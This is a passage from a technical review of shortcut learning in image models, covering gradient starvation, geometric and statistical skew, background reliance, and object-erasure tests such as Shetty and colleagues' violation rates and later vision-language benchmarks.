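which follows from differentiating the cross-entropy loss. At the start of training, when scores are near zero, the pull is 0.5. Once the grass has raised a cow's score to 5, the pull is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The picture still shows a perfectly good cow, but it now contributes very little to learning the cow's shape.

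*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) called this gradient starvation and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) then proved that in a simplified network with two linked features, the stronger one feature is, the less the trained network responds to the other.

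Their best-known experiment supports this less clearly than it seems. It uses Colored MNIST, in which a network has to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the group, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey digits. However, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can be right at most 75% of the time, while colour is right about 85% of the time in training. As in the first cow example, the best classifier follows the cue that looks less reliable for good statistical reasons, so starvation isn't needed to explain the result.

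Pezeshki and colleagues made a more informative comparison between an ordinary network and one trained with a penalty on large scores, which keeps each image's influence on training from fading. When they removed the digits and left only the colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. With digits and colours together, the ordinary network scored about 24% and the modified one 67%, so the modified network had evidently learned shape as well. They chose the penalty's strength using the test condition, as is usual for this task. The result therefore shows that a penalty can change what a network learns, but not that researchers could find the right penalty without such a test.

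They compare the problem to learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position right, so training doesn't push it to learn chess. In their view, learning the arrows is harmless in itself, but learning nothing else is a problem. Starvation can even help when the test images contain the same strong cue, because a network that ignores weaker features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

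### Geometric and statistical skew

In both of these accounts, the background has some advantage over the shape, such as being simpler or stronger. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which the background offers neither a simpler boundary nor better accuracy. In these tasks, a straight boundary based on shape separates the classes perfectly, while the background has only two values and sometimes has the one that usually goes with the other class.

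In the simplest task of telling cows from camels, the shape is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, the background is also +1 or −1, and all four combinations of shape and background occur. The classifier with the widest gap between the classes gives the background a weight of zero, no matter how often the background matches the animal. On real images, the same type of classifier does use the background, so the correlation between background and animal can't explain this by itself.

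Nagarajan and colleagues found, on two standard image datasets, that separating a large number of real images by shape takes larger weights than separating a small number. They did not explain why, but they suspect that larger samples contain more unusual examples. As in the SVM formula, the classifier that leaves the widest gap is also the one with the smallest weights. It can keep its weights small by using the background for the many cows on grass and camels on sand, and then it needs the shape mainly to correct the few exceptions.

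They call this geometric skew. Let *r* be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight *w* satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\;w\;\le\;\frac1r-1$$

If the exceptions are as hard to separate as the whole dataset, *r* is 1 and *w* can't be above zero. If *r* is 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6. Changing an animal's background then moves its score by at least 1.2, which reverses the answer if the score was only 1 on the correct side. In an experiment with handwritten digits and an added two-valued "background", accuracy on digits with reversed backgrounds fell steadily as the background matched the label more often in training.

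A second problem is that gradient descent is stopped after a finite time. In the task with four combinations, the first steps increase the weights on shape and background in the ratio 1 to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of images with a matching background. With *p* at 0.95, the background gets 0.9 times as much weight as the shape. Later steps correct this slowly because each image's gradient is small by then. The background's relative influence shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the training time, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps removes about a quarter of it.

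To test this statistical skew separately, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image in a set, one with a cue that matched its label and one with a cue that did not. They then copied the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies don't change the geometry, because a boundary that separates one image also separates its duplicates. Networks trained on the enlarged set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue. This held for a simple network on digits and for a ResNet on small photographs with a coloured line added.

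The design isolates the effect of frequency better than the Colored MNIST experiment does. It is also relevant to building benchmarks, because adding more photographs of cows on grass can strengthen the association between cows and grass even when the photographs of cows in unusual settings remain in the dataset.

### How easily a network can extract a cue

Backgrounds also have an advantage because they often fill more of the picture than the object does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They compare a network's reliance on a cue with that of the statistically best classifier. The best classifier relies on context too, as in the first cow example, so only reliance beyond that level needs another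 explanation.

In one experiment, a ResNet classified images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. When each colour indicated the correct class 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger object's colour, and this reliance grew with the difference in size. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more reliable.

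The paper's theoretical analysis describes how a cue's scale and reliability trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let *a* be the scale at which a cue appears in the input, and let *μ* be the distance of each class's average from the boundary, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *aμ*. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. So the less reliable cue has more influence if its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation uses several approximations, and it shows which cue the network prefers but not how strongly.

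Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias in linear models and more in deeper networks. But the linear classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed do use the background. So context shortcuts don't always require nonlinearity, even if it makes a network more sensitive to the scale of a cue.

Photographs give similar results. Hermann and colleagues used pictures of birds that other researchers had pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird a 99% reliable cue, and as they made the background more predictive in training, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than the best possible classifier's would have. Accuracy on these images rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. This is the most direct evidence that properties of the background other than its correlation with the label make networks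 rely on it, although the combinations of bird and background were artificial.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that the preference for a wide gap between classes, on which geometric skew depends, isn't the only cause of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses networks through the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that describes a very wide network by how similarly it treats each pair of inputs. The kernel can be split into patterns of different strength, and shortcut features are among the strongest. They continue to dominate the network's output after training has converged, and can do so even when the analysis controls the gap between the classes.

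*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network. The intended rule is "exclusive or", in which the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input alone predicts the label. The data also contain a spurious cue with a simple linear relation to the label. The paper proves that, in this one artificial problem, the cue competes with the intended rule during training and eventually suppresses it. The experiments on simplicity bias and starvation show a form of the same competition.

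Randomness in training also affects how much a classifier relies on shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats shortcut and intended features as competing strategies whose shares change over time, as in models of animal populations. It finds that noise in the data can keep the shortcut dominant, and that optimisation noise, which depends on the step size and the number of images per step, also changes the shares.

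*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data, layer by layer, to find where shortcuts arise. The early layers mainly added information about the spurious cue, while the deep layers mainly lost information about the intended one. This pattern varied with the dataset and architecture. If a network still encodes a cow's shape in its early layers, retraining only the later layers might recover it, but a network that never learned the shape would need more than that.

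These mechanisms are hard to tell apart in ordinary photographs. A meadow is large, has a simple colour and appears in most photographs of cows, so any of the mechanisms would lead a network to learn it early. The controlled experiments show that each mechanism can operate, but not how much each contributes in a classifier trained on ImageNet. Nagarajan and colleagues write that there is "no one unique mechanism", even in the simplest tasks.

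### People use context too

None of this makes it wrong to use context. People use it constantly, and Torralba, Murphy and Freeman had deliberately built it into object detectors by 2005. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared people with models on 2,259 pictures of objects in their original scene, in another scene, or with almost no surroundings. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the object inside a marked box. CRTNet, the paper's own model, chose from 55 classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by object size in degrees of visual angle. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

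| Object size | People, original scene | People, almost no context | People, wrong scene | CRTNet, original scene | CRTNet, almost no context | CRTNet, wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1° | 56.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 50.2 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| 1.75–2.25° | 66.8 | 38.9 | 22.3 | 78.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| 3.5–4.5° | 78.9 | 62.0 | 38.8 | 91.5 | 76.6 | 51.1 |
| 7–9° | 88.7 | 77.4 | 59.0 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 66.4 |

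The original scene raises people's accuracy from 10% to 56% for the smallest objects, but by only 11 points for the largest. Geirhos and colleagues write that missing context affects people's answers much less than networks' answers, but this evidently depends on how well people can see the object.

The wrong scene also misleads people. Even on the largest objects, their accuracy is 18 points lower in a wrong scene than with almost no context. Some of this loss comes from the unnatural edges and sizes that pasting leaves, since people also did worse when the object was pasted into a suitable scene (70.7%). Accuracy is lower in an unsuitable pasted scene than in a suitable one by about 12 points for people and 21 for CRTNet, which fell from 87.7% to 66.4%. People seem to resist misleading context better than this model does, but it still lowers their accuracy substantially when they have only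 a glimpse.

Bomatter and colleagues found similar effects in computer-generated rooms. When they made a small object float 25 centimetres above its usual place, people recognised it slightly less often than against a plain grey background. Enlarging an object to two, three or four times its normal size also reduced accuracy, although larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

A classifier should not let context override an object in plain view. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and that one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Such errors barely affect a benchmark score, but they may matter a great deal to the maker of a self-driving car if the car encounters a cow on a road.

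CRTNet has a mechanism meant to prevent this. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its context, and estimates its confidence *p* in the first. The final answer is

$$y=p\,y_{\text{object}}+(1-p)\,y_{\text{object and context}}$$

Suppose the prediction from the object alone gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, while the prediction that includes context gives it 0.2 because of the beach. With *p* at 0.8, the combined probability is 0.76, and the answer is "cow". With *p* at 0.2, the combined probability is 0.34. The losses in the table show that the mechanism doesn't fully protect the model, perhaps because CRTNet learned from ordinary photographs, in which the context is rarely misleading.

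### What makes a cue spurious?

The two positions are compatible if the weight of the context depends on how clearly the object appears. Suppose the animal in the cow example is clearly visible in 80% of the images and mostly hidden in the rest. If the shape cue is right 99% of the time in the clear images and 54% of the time in the others, it is right 90% of the time overall. The log-odds for shape are then 4.60 when the animal is clear and 0.16 when it is mostly hidden, compared with 2.94 for the background. A classifier that can tell the two kinds of image apart should follow the shape when the animal is clear and the background when it is mostly hidden. The same reasoning applies to blurred objects.

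| Rule | Benchmark | Random backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the background | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Always follow the shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the shape if it is clear, otherwise the background | 98.2% | 89.2% | 79.2% |

The mixed rule scores best on the benchmark and less than one point below the shape rule when backgrounds are random. Under the mixed rule, the background never overrides a clear view of the animal. The rule still does worse than the shape rule when backgrounds are swapped, so even careful use of context depends on whether the background still predicts the animal where someone uses the model.

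Nagarajan and colleagues make this dependence part of their definition. They look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across all the settings where it might have to work. They call the features it uses invariant and all others spurious. In the original example, shape is right 90% of the time. Suppose the background matches the animal in 92% to 97% of images, depending on the country. A classifier that follows the background is then right at least 92% of the time in every country, so the background isn't spurious. If the background matches in only 80% of images in one country, following the shape is safer, and the background becomes spurious.

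As with water and boats, whether a cue is spurious depends on how well it predicts the label where someone will use the model, not on whether it belongs to the object or the background. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. The texture belongs to the object, but in this picture it leads to the wrong label.

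## How did Shetty and colleagues measure dependence on other objects in the picture?

Shetty and colleagues tested whether a classifier recognises, for example, a keyboard by its keys or by the monitor behind it. They erased one object at a time from a picture and compared the model's outputs. In about a third of their cases on COCO, a classifier scored a picture without the object higher than a picture that had the object but lacked one of the other objects around it. They treated only other labelled objects as context, so the results don't cover dependence on lighting or the type of scene.

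### Erasing an object

The method needs photographs in which people have already outlined the objects, such as those in COCO and ADE20k. To erase an object such as a monitor, Shetty and colleagues take its mask, the pixels inside its outline. They widen the mask slightly so that no rim of the monitor remains, then blank out every pixel in the widened mask. An inpainting network, trained to fill holes in pictures, covers the gap with plausible background texture. They then run the model under test on the edited picture. They need only its output, so the procedure works for any classifier or segmentation model.

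The inpainting network does poorly on large objects because it has to generate most of the picture, so Shetty and colleagues erase only objects that fill less than 30% of the image. As a result, they can't measure how much a racket's score depends on a tennis player who fills half of the photograph, for example.

### The keyboard and the monitors

A keyboard classifier should give a picture with a keyboard at least as high a score as the same picture without the keyboard, even if some other object is missing. Let *I* be the original picture, *I* − *c* the picture with object *c* erased, and $S_c$ the classifier's score for class *c*. The condition is

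$$S_c(I-d)\;\ge\;S_c(I-c)\quad\text{for every other erasable object } d \text{ in } I$$

In one of their examples, the keyboard classifier gives a higher score to the image with the monitors but no keyboard (4.67) than to the image with the keyboard but no monitors (1.99), which violates the condition.

The classifier turns a score *S* into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>). The desk without monitors scores 1.99, or 88%, so the classifier would still detect the keyboard there. It is clearly wrong about the other picture, which scores 4.67, or 99%, even though it contains no keyboard.

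The violation rate V-min is the share of pictures with object *c* in which erasing at least one companion brings the score below that of the picture without *c*:

$$V^{\min}(c)=\frac{\#\{I:\ \min_{d}S_c(I-d)<S_c(I-c)\}}{\#\{I:\ c\in I\}}$$

V-mean is more lenient because it uses the average over all companions instead of the minimum. Suppose the desk also has a mouse and a cup, and the keyboard's score is 6.0 without the mouse and 6.2 without the cup. The lowest of the three scores is 1.99, so the picture counts towards V-min, but it doesn't count towards V-mean because the average is 4.73, just above 4.67.

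### High precision, many violations

Shetty and colleagues applied the test to a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 39,000 COCO images. Its mAP on COCO was 0.60, close to the published result for a similar network. V-min averaged 34% across the classes, and V-mean averaged 24%.

The mouse classifier violated the strict condition in more than 90% of cases, although its AP was 0.88. The classifiers for keyboards, sinks and tennis rackets also had APs above 0.8 but violated the condition in more than half of cases. AP doesn't reveal the problem because the test images also show most of these objects alongside the things they usually appear with.

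The classifiers for zebras, elephants and giraffes had high AP and few violations. These animals are easy to recognise, while a computer mouse is small and usually sits near a monitor that is much easier to detect. This pattern fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely too much on cues they can easily extract, although Shetty and colleagues didn't vary the objects' size to test this.

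V-min is stricter for pictures with more objects, because erasing any one of them could cause a violation. Suppose erasing each companion has an independent 5% chance of pushing the score too low. The chance of a violation is then 5% in a picture with one companion and 40% in a picture with ten. Part of the 34% may therefore be due to crowded scenes. V-mean is less sensitive to the number of objects, and at 24% it still shows a substantial problem.

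Both rates also miss cases where one object is evidence against another. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, describe a classifier that treats a cat as a sign that there is no tie. Erasing the cat would raise the tie's score, and an increase can't violate the condition. They instead count how often the classifier's answer changes in either direction.

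When Shetty and colleagues covered the people in pictures that showed both people and tennis rackets, the classifier's answer changed in 63% of cases. On unedited COCO images of rackets, it was right 86.6% of the time with people present and 41.2% without. Rackets without players may be harder to see for other reasons, such as being partly hidden in a bag, which could explain some of the gap between those two figures. Such reasons can't explain the changed answers in the first test, which compared the same picture with and without the players.

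### Roads and sidewalks without cars

For segmentation, Shetty and colleagues measure how the labels of the remaining regions change after an object is gone. They calculate the IoU of class *c* in the original picture and again after erasing object *d*. If the difference is at least a threshold α, they count class *c* as affected:

$$AR(c,d)=\frac{\#\{I:\ |\Delta\mathrm{IoU}_{c,d}|\ge\alpha\}}{\#\{I:\ c\in I \text{ and } d\in I\}}$$

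Suppose α is 0.1 and 100 pictures show both cars and a sidewalk. If erasing the cars changes the sidewalk's IoU by 0.1 or more in 22 of them, AR is 22%.

They tested UperNet, a standard segmentation network, on ADE20k. Erasing cars affected the network's segmentation of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. In some examples, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the cars were gone, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car. Other dependencies are harmless. For example, erasing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in half the images, often because the network then labelled the pot as a trash can, which an empty pot resembles.

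Four other networks had AR values of 18% to 22% for the effect of removing cars on sidewalk segmentation, so the dependence is not limited to one architecture. Their overall accuracy, measured by mean IoU, ranged from 0.324 to 0.420, and the most accurate of the four was also the most sensitive to missing cars.

AR includes improvements as well as losses, because the formula ignores the sign of the change. For example, erasing a lamp improved the segmentation of ceiling lights, and erasing armchairs improved the segmentation of chairs and sofas. Most of the average changes were losses. The percentages also depend on α, and Shetty and colleagues don't state which value they used.

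Unedited photographs provide a check that doesn't depend on inpainting. UperNet's IoU was 0.86 for roads and 0.67 for sidewalks in the 258 ADE20k test images with cars, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 in the 149 images without cars. But streets without cars may be harder to segment anyway, since they could include narrow lanes and footpaths that even a person might struggle to classify as road or not. The 0.27 gap for sidewalks is therefore probably larger than the effect of the missing cars alone.

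### Training on pictures with objects erased

Shetty and colleagues then used the same edits to reduce the dependence. Their simplest method for classification is to erase a randomly chosen object from training pictures and remove its label. A picture of a desk keeps the label "keyboard" if the monitor is erased, but loses it if the keyboard is erased, even though the monitor is still there.

Their other remedy adds a penalty, called a hinge loss, for violating the condition:

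$$L_h(I)=\sum_{c\in I}\max\Bigl(0,\;S_c(I-c)-\min_{d\ne c}S_c(I-d)\Bigr)$$

For the keyboard picture, the penalty is 4.67 − 1.99, or 2.68. After training with this loss, the classifier scored the picture 3.40 without the monitors and 1.39 without the keyboard, so the penalty was zero.

| Training on all 39,000 images | mAP, COCO | mAP, pictures with one object | V-min | V-mean | mAP, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
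| Original pictures only | 0.60 | 0.62 | 34% | 24% | 0.50 |
| Random removal | 0.61 | 0.65 | 32% | 22% | 0.54 |
| Hinge loss | 0.60 | 0.63 | 25% | 14% | 0.52 |

Shetty and colleagues used 1,071 images, covering 29 COCO classes, from UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual situations. Both remedies improved results on UnRel without lowering mAP on COCO. With the hinge loss, violations for "mouse" fell from 95% to below 36%, and those for "keyboard" fell from 58% to 28%.

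However, a low violation rate doesn't guarantee good results in unusual scenes. Random removal reduced V-min by only two points but gave the best mAP on UnRel. The hinge loss reduced V-min much more, as expected since it trains directly on the condition, but improved mAP on UnRel less. When Shetty and colleagues trained only on the 30,000 pictures with at least two objects, the hinge loss did better on UnRel, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.49 for random removal and 0.46 without edits. Training on edited pictures therefore helped in both cases, but neither remedy was consistently better.

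The condition concerns only the order of two scores, so a classifier can satisfy it and still be wrong about both pictures. After hinge-loss training, the score of 1.39 for the desk without a keyboard still corresponds to a probability of 80%. In another example, a fork's score was −2.12 with the fork present and a companion erased, and −1.22 with the fork erased. Training changed these scores to −3.98 and −5.06, which corrected their order but lowered the probability assigned to the real fork from about 11% to 2%.

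Plumb and colleagues criticise random removal because it doesn't break the correlation between objects. They consider 200 pictures, of which 90 show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person, and 90 neither. Erasing one of the two objects at random from each picture that contains either, and adding the results to the originals, changes these counts to 90, 55, 55 and 110 respectively. The share of pictures with a racket falls from 90% to 62% among those with a person, and rises from 10% to 33% among those without. A person is therefore weaker evidence for a racket than before, but still useful to a classifier. Traces of editing also become a cue, since only 45 of the 110 edited pictures contain a racket.

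For segmentation, the choice of which object to erase made a large difference. Choosing at random lowered UperNet's mean IoU on ADE20k from 0.377 to 0.320, which Shetty and colleagues attribute to large objects, such as beds and sofas, that the inpainting network couldn't replace well. Their best version more often erased objects that UperNet already segmented easily, and penalised UperNet for still predicting the erased class in the filled area. It reached a mean IoU of 0.385 and reduced AR for the effect of cars from 21% to 9% on roads and from 22% to 14% on sidewalks.

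| IoU on unedited images | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UperNet | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with erased objects | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The gap for sidewalks shrank from 0.27 to 0.19. Some of the remaining gap must come from dependence that the training didn't remove, since erasing cars still affected 14% of the sidewalks. The rest could come from harder scenes.

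The results were less consistent in a smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks. The table gives the mean IoU on all test images, on those with at least two of the three classes, and on those with only one.

| Training images | Training method | All | Two or more classes | One class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 5,000) | Original pictures | 0.774 | 0.797 | 0.670 |
| All (about 5,000) | With erased objects | 0.742 | 0.754 | 0.675 |
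| Two or more classes (about 3,300) | Original pictures | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.520 |
| Two or more classes (about 3,300) | With erased objects | 0.820 | 0.860 | 0.646 |

When the training set had no pictures with a single class, adding edited pictures raised the IoU on single-class pictures from 0.520 to 0.646, as intended. But when the training set already had real single-class pictures, the edits barely improved the IoU on them and lowered the overall IoU from 0.774 to 0.742. Oddly, the best of the four models had the smaller training set, and adding 1,700 real pictures to that set lowered the overall IoU from 0.820 to 0.742. Results may vary widely between training runs in this experiment, so the individual numbers deserve little weight.

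### Could the edits themselves mislead the models?

An inpainted area may contain blur or repeated texture, and a model might react to these traces instead of the object's absence. Shetty and colleagues argue that if traces were responsible, every removal should affect the segmentation. They found that erasing most objects has little effect on most classes, and only a few specific pairs have high AR values.

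The argument rules out traces of erasing that disturb the whole picture, but not traces that disturb only the area around the erased object. Cars stand on roads and next to sidewalks, so filling the hole left by a car changes pixels where the network has to tell road from sidewalk. Erasing a lamp on a bedside table would leave no such traces near a road.

Shetty and colleagues report a more direct test in their supplement. They flipped the car's mask horizontally and inpainted that area, which left the car in place but altered a region of the same size and shape. This barely changed the segmentation, whereas erasing the car changed it considerably. They show this for one picture with a car and one with a street sign. Running the same test on the whole dataset would have shown how much of the 21% and 22% comes from editing.

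Traces of the erased object are another problem. *BEAF* (2024), which erases objects to test vision-language models, gives the example of a cat's tail left behind after the rest of the cat is erased. Reporting a cat in that picture is reasonable because the tail is still visible. In the keyboard test, a leftover shadow or cable could similarly raise the score of the picture without a keyboard and produce a violation unrelated to the monitors.

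Researchers can also repeat a study with a different inpainting method. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measures how much erasing an object changes how people and vision-language models describe a scene. It first used a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and then recreated 1,306 edited scenes with an older type of inpainting network. The difference between people and models remained, so the diffusion model is unlikely to have caused it.

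No edit can leave an object without any context, because something has to fill the space around it. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) made everything outside an object grey and gave the picture to ten image encoders. They averaged each encoder's output over the object's pixels and searched about 845,000 COCO objects for the most similar one. The share of searches that found an object of the right class fell to between 28% and 67% of its value with the full picture. For the smallest third of objects, it fell to 20% on average, compared with 80% for the largest third.

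When a search failed, the encoder's output had become more similar to its output for objects on plain backgrounds, so the grey area had influenced the result as a new context. Replacing the grey with blurred or shuffled pixels hardly changed the ranking of the encoders, but a stable ranking doesn't show how much accuracy an encoder would lose without any misleading fill. Shetty and colleagues inpainted with plausible texture, which at least avoids large grey areas that rarely appear in photographs.

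### Pasting objects in

A year before this work was published at a conference, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) had tried the reverse in *The Elephant in the Room*, cutting an object out of one COCO picture, pasting it into another and running object detectors on the result. In their best-known example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting some cups and books that the elephant didn't touch.

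To measure such effects, they matched the boxes found before and after pasting and averaged the overlap of the matching boxes, counting a missing box as zero. If the detector originally found four objects and one disappears while the other boxes stay the same, the average is 0.75. They did this for 29 pictures, with the pasted object at many positions in each. The table shows the percentage of positions where the average fell below a given level.

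| Positions included | Below 0.5 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Most of the large changes occurred where the pasted object hid part of another one, which would make detection harder for people too. Even without overlap, pasting caused a large change at 4.5% of positions, though this is much rarer than you would expect from the elephant pictures.

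Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is that detectors mix features from an object with features from its surroundings. They examined a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. The label was still wrong when they blanked everything outside the cat's box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blanked the parts of the box around the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

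Pasting an elephant into a living room may disrupt detection because the detector has never seen the two together, or because pasting leaves hard edges that are rare in photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues got similar errors when they copied an object within its own picture, where the combination of objects was familiar. Their experiment therefore shows that distant pixels can change a detection, but not that the detector has learned which objects belong together. The removal experiments are better evidence of learned associations because their effects depend on specific pairs of objects, such as cars and sidewalks.

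### Newer tests of detectors

Current detectors still make errors when objects are moved or pasted, mostly by missing those objects. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five detectors on edited COCO pictures. When they moved an object within its own scene and inpainted the hole, AP averaged about 94% of its original level. Rotating the object reduced AP to 57%, but a rotated object also looks different, so this loss isn't due to context alone.

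They also took pictures with a single object and replaced the background with another natural scene. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The increase in missed objects is large partly because the detectors missed few to begin with, since average precision stayed at 78% to 93% of its original level. Zlotnikov and colleagues report a similar pattern on unedited pictures when they sort objects by how often they occur in the type of scene shown, so the editing can't be the only cause.

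An object's position can affect detection more than its identity does. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inpainted a robot at random places on a road and ran Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in a text prompt. The detector repeatedly missed the robot in certain parts of the picture but found it in others, so a test that inserts each object at only one place could easily mislead.

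*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) provides a much larger collection of pictures for such tests. Three vision-language models judged whether each inserted object fit its scene, based on its location, its size and the other objects present. The dataset includes labels for the 73,929 pictures on which all three models agreed. These labels don't rely on human judgment, so they could contain errors that all three models share.

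### Erasing objects for vision-language models

Researchers soon extended the removal test to models that answer questions about pictures. *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) found that erasing objects could change a model's answers, and that training on edited pictures made this less common. Later studies edit pictures with diffusion models, which can replace an object as well as erase it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, come closest to the original question. They replaced one object in a COCO picture with something that rarely appears alongside a second object in the picture, then asked models whether the second object was there. For example, if a bear replaces a person on skis but the skis remain, the correct answer to "Are there skis?" is still yes. Accuracy on such questions fell by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points in nine models, with the largest drop, from 81.9% to 73.8%,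 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These losses are much smaller than the violation rates that Shetty and colleagues found, but the two measures aren't comparable, because a violation requires only that two scores are in the wrong order, while a loss of accuracy requires the answer to change. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting may damage the remaining object, so some of the loss may be unrelated to context. They removed poor edits by hand to limit this.

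Models make more errors when the question is about an object that has been erased from the picture. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of objects that often occur together and erased one of them, such as the wheels under a skateboard. Without step-by-step reasoning, models from the Qwen and InternVL families answered 38.6% to 64.5% of the questions correctly. However, many of the questions were deliberately misleading. One asked what the wheels were made of, with "there are no wheels" as one of four options. The low scores therefore reflect both reliance on context and a tendency to accept what a question assumes.

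Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, used a more neutral question. They erased an essential part of an object, such as an aeroplane's engines, and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models correctly chose "not visible" in 44% to 75% of cases, although they recognised the part in at least 93% of the original pictures. Some of the errors were cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest score, answered "hard to see" in 40% of cases and "clearly visible" in only 16%.

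Guo and colleagues also told the models that an object detector had found no such part. This helped several models but left most of them below 75%. The study used only 118 pictures, too few to establish how common the error is. It also tested associations between a whole object and its parts, such as an aeroplane and its engines, which may be stronger than associations between separate objects, such as a monitor and a keyboard.

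## How much do classifiers rely on the background?

Shetty and colleagues could erase a monitor or a car from a picture, but erasing the grass, water or wall that fills much of a typical photograph would leave a hole. To measure how much classifiers rely on these surroundings, researchers cut out the labelled object and test classifiers on the object alone, on the rest of the image, or on the object in front of a different background. "Background" here means everything outside the labelled object, including any other objects.

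The results seem to disagree, in large part because they concern three different claims about backgrounds. In one test, a standard classifier loses 14 percentage points of accuracy, while in another, researchers can find a misleading background for 87.5% of objects.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The background is informative | Train a model on backgrounds alone and see whether it beats chance |
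| An ordinary model can use the background | Train a model on whole images and test it on backgrounds alone |
| An ordinary model does use the background when the object is visible | Keep the object, change the background and compare the answers |

A classifier may be able to use the background even if the background doesn't change its output when the animal is in plain view. Suppose a classifier for cows and camels adds a score for shape to a score for background, and outputs "cow" if the total is above zero and "camel" if it is below. A meadow adds 1 and a camel's shape subtracts 4. An empty meadow scores 1, so the classifier labels it a cow. A camel in a meadow scores −3, so the classifier correctly labels it a camel.

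### Classifying backgrounds without objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained a separate copy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, on each of three versions of ImageNet's 1,000-class dataset. The first version had the whole images, the second only the objects, cropped along their bounding boxes, and the third only the backgrounds, with the boxes blacked out. They tested each network on all three versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 0.1%.

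| Trained on | Tested on whole images | Objects | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 58.2 | 50.7 | 3.8 |
| Objects | 33.4 | 60.8 | 1.4 |
| Backgrounds | 4.3 | 1.7 | 14.4 |

The 14.4% in the bottom row shows that ImageNet's backgrounds are informative. The 3.8% in the top row shows that a network trained on whole images can use them too, though much less well. Part of the difference may come from the black rectangles, which were not in that network's training images.

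The black rectangles also reveal the size and proportions of the objects they cover. A long, low rectangle is more likely to cover a train than a frog, so the 14.4% score doesn't measure the background alone. On the other hand, the test set included pictures in which the object's box covers nearly everything, and no network could classify many of those correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the networks with people. They merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and asked volunteers who knew these classes to name the objects. On backgrounds alone, AlexNet got 41.7% right and people 18.4%. On objects alone, people got 81.3% right and AlexNet 75.3%.

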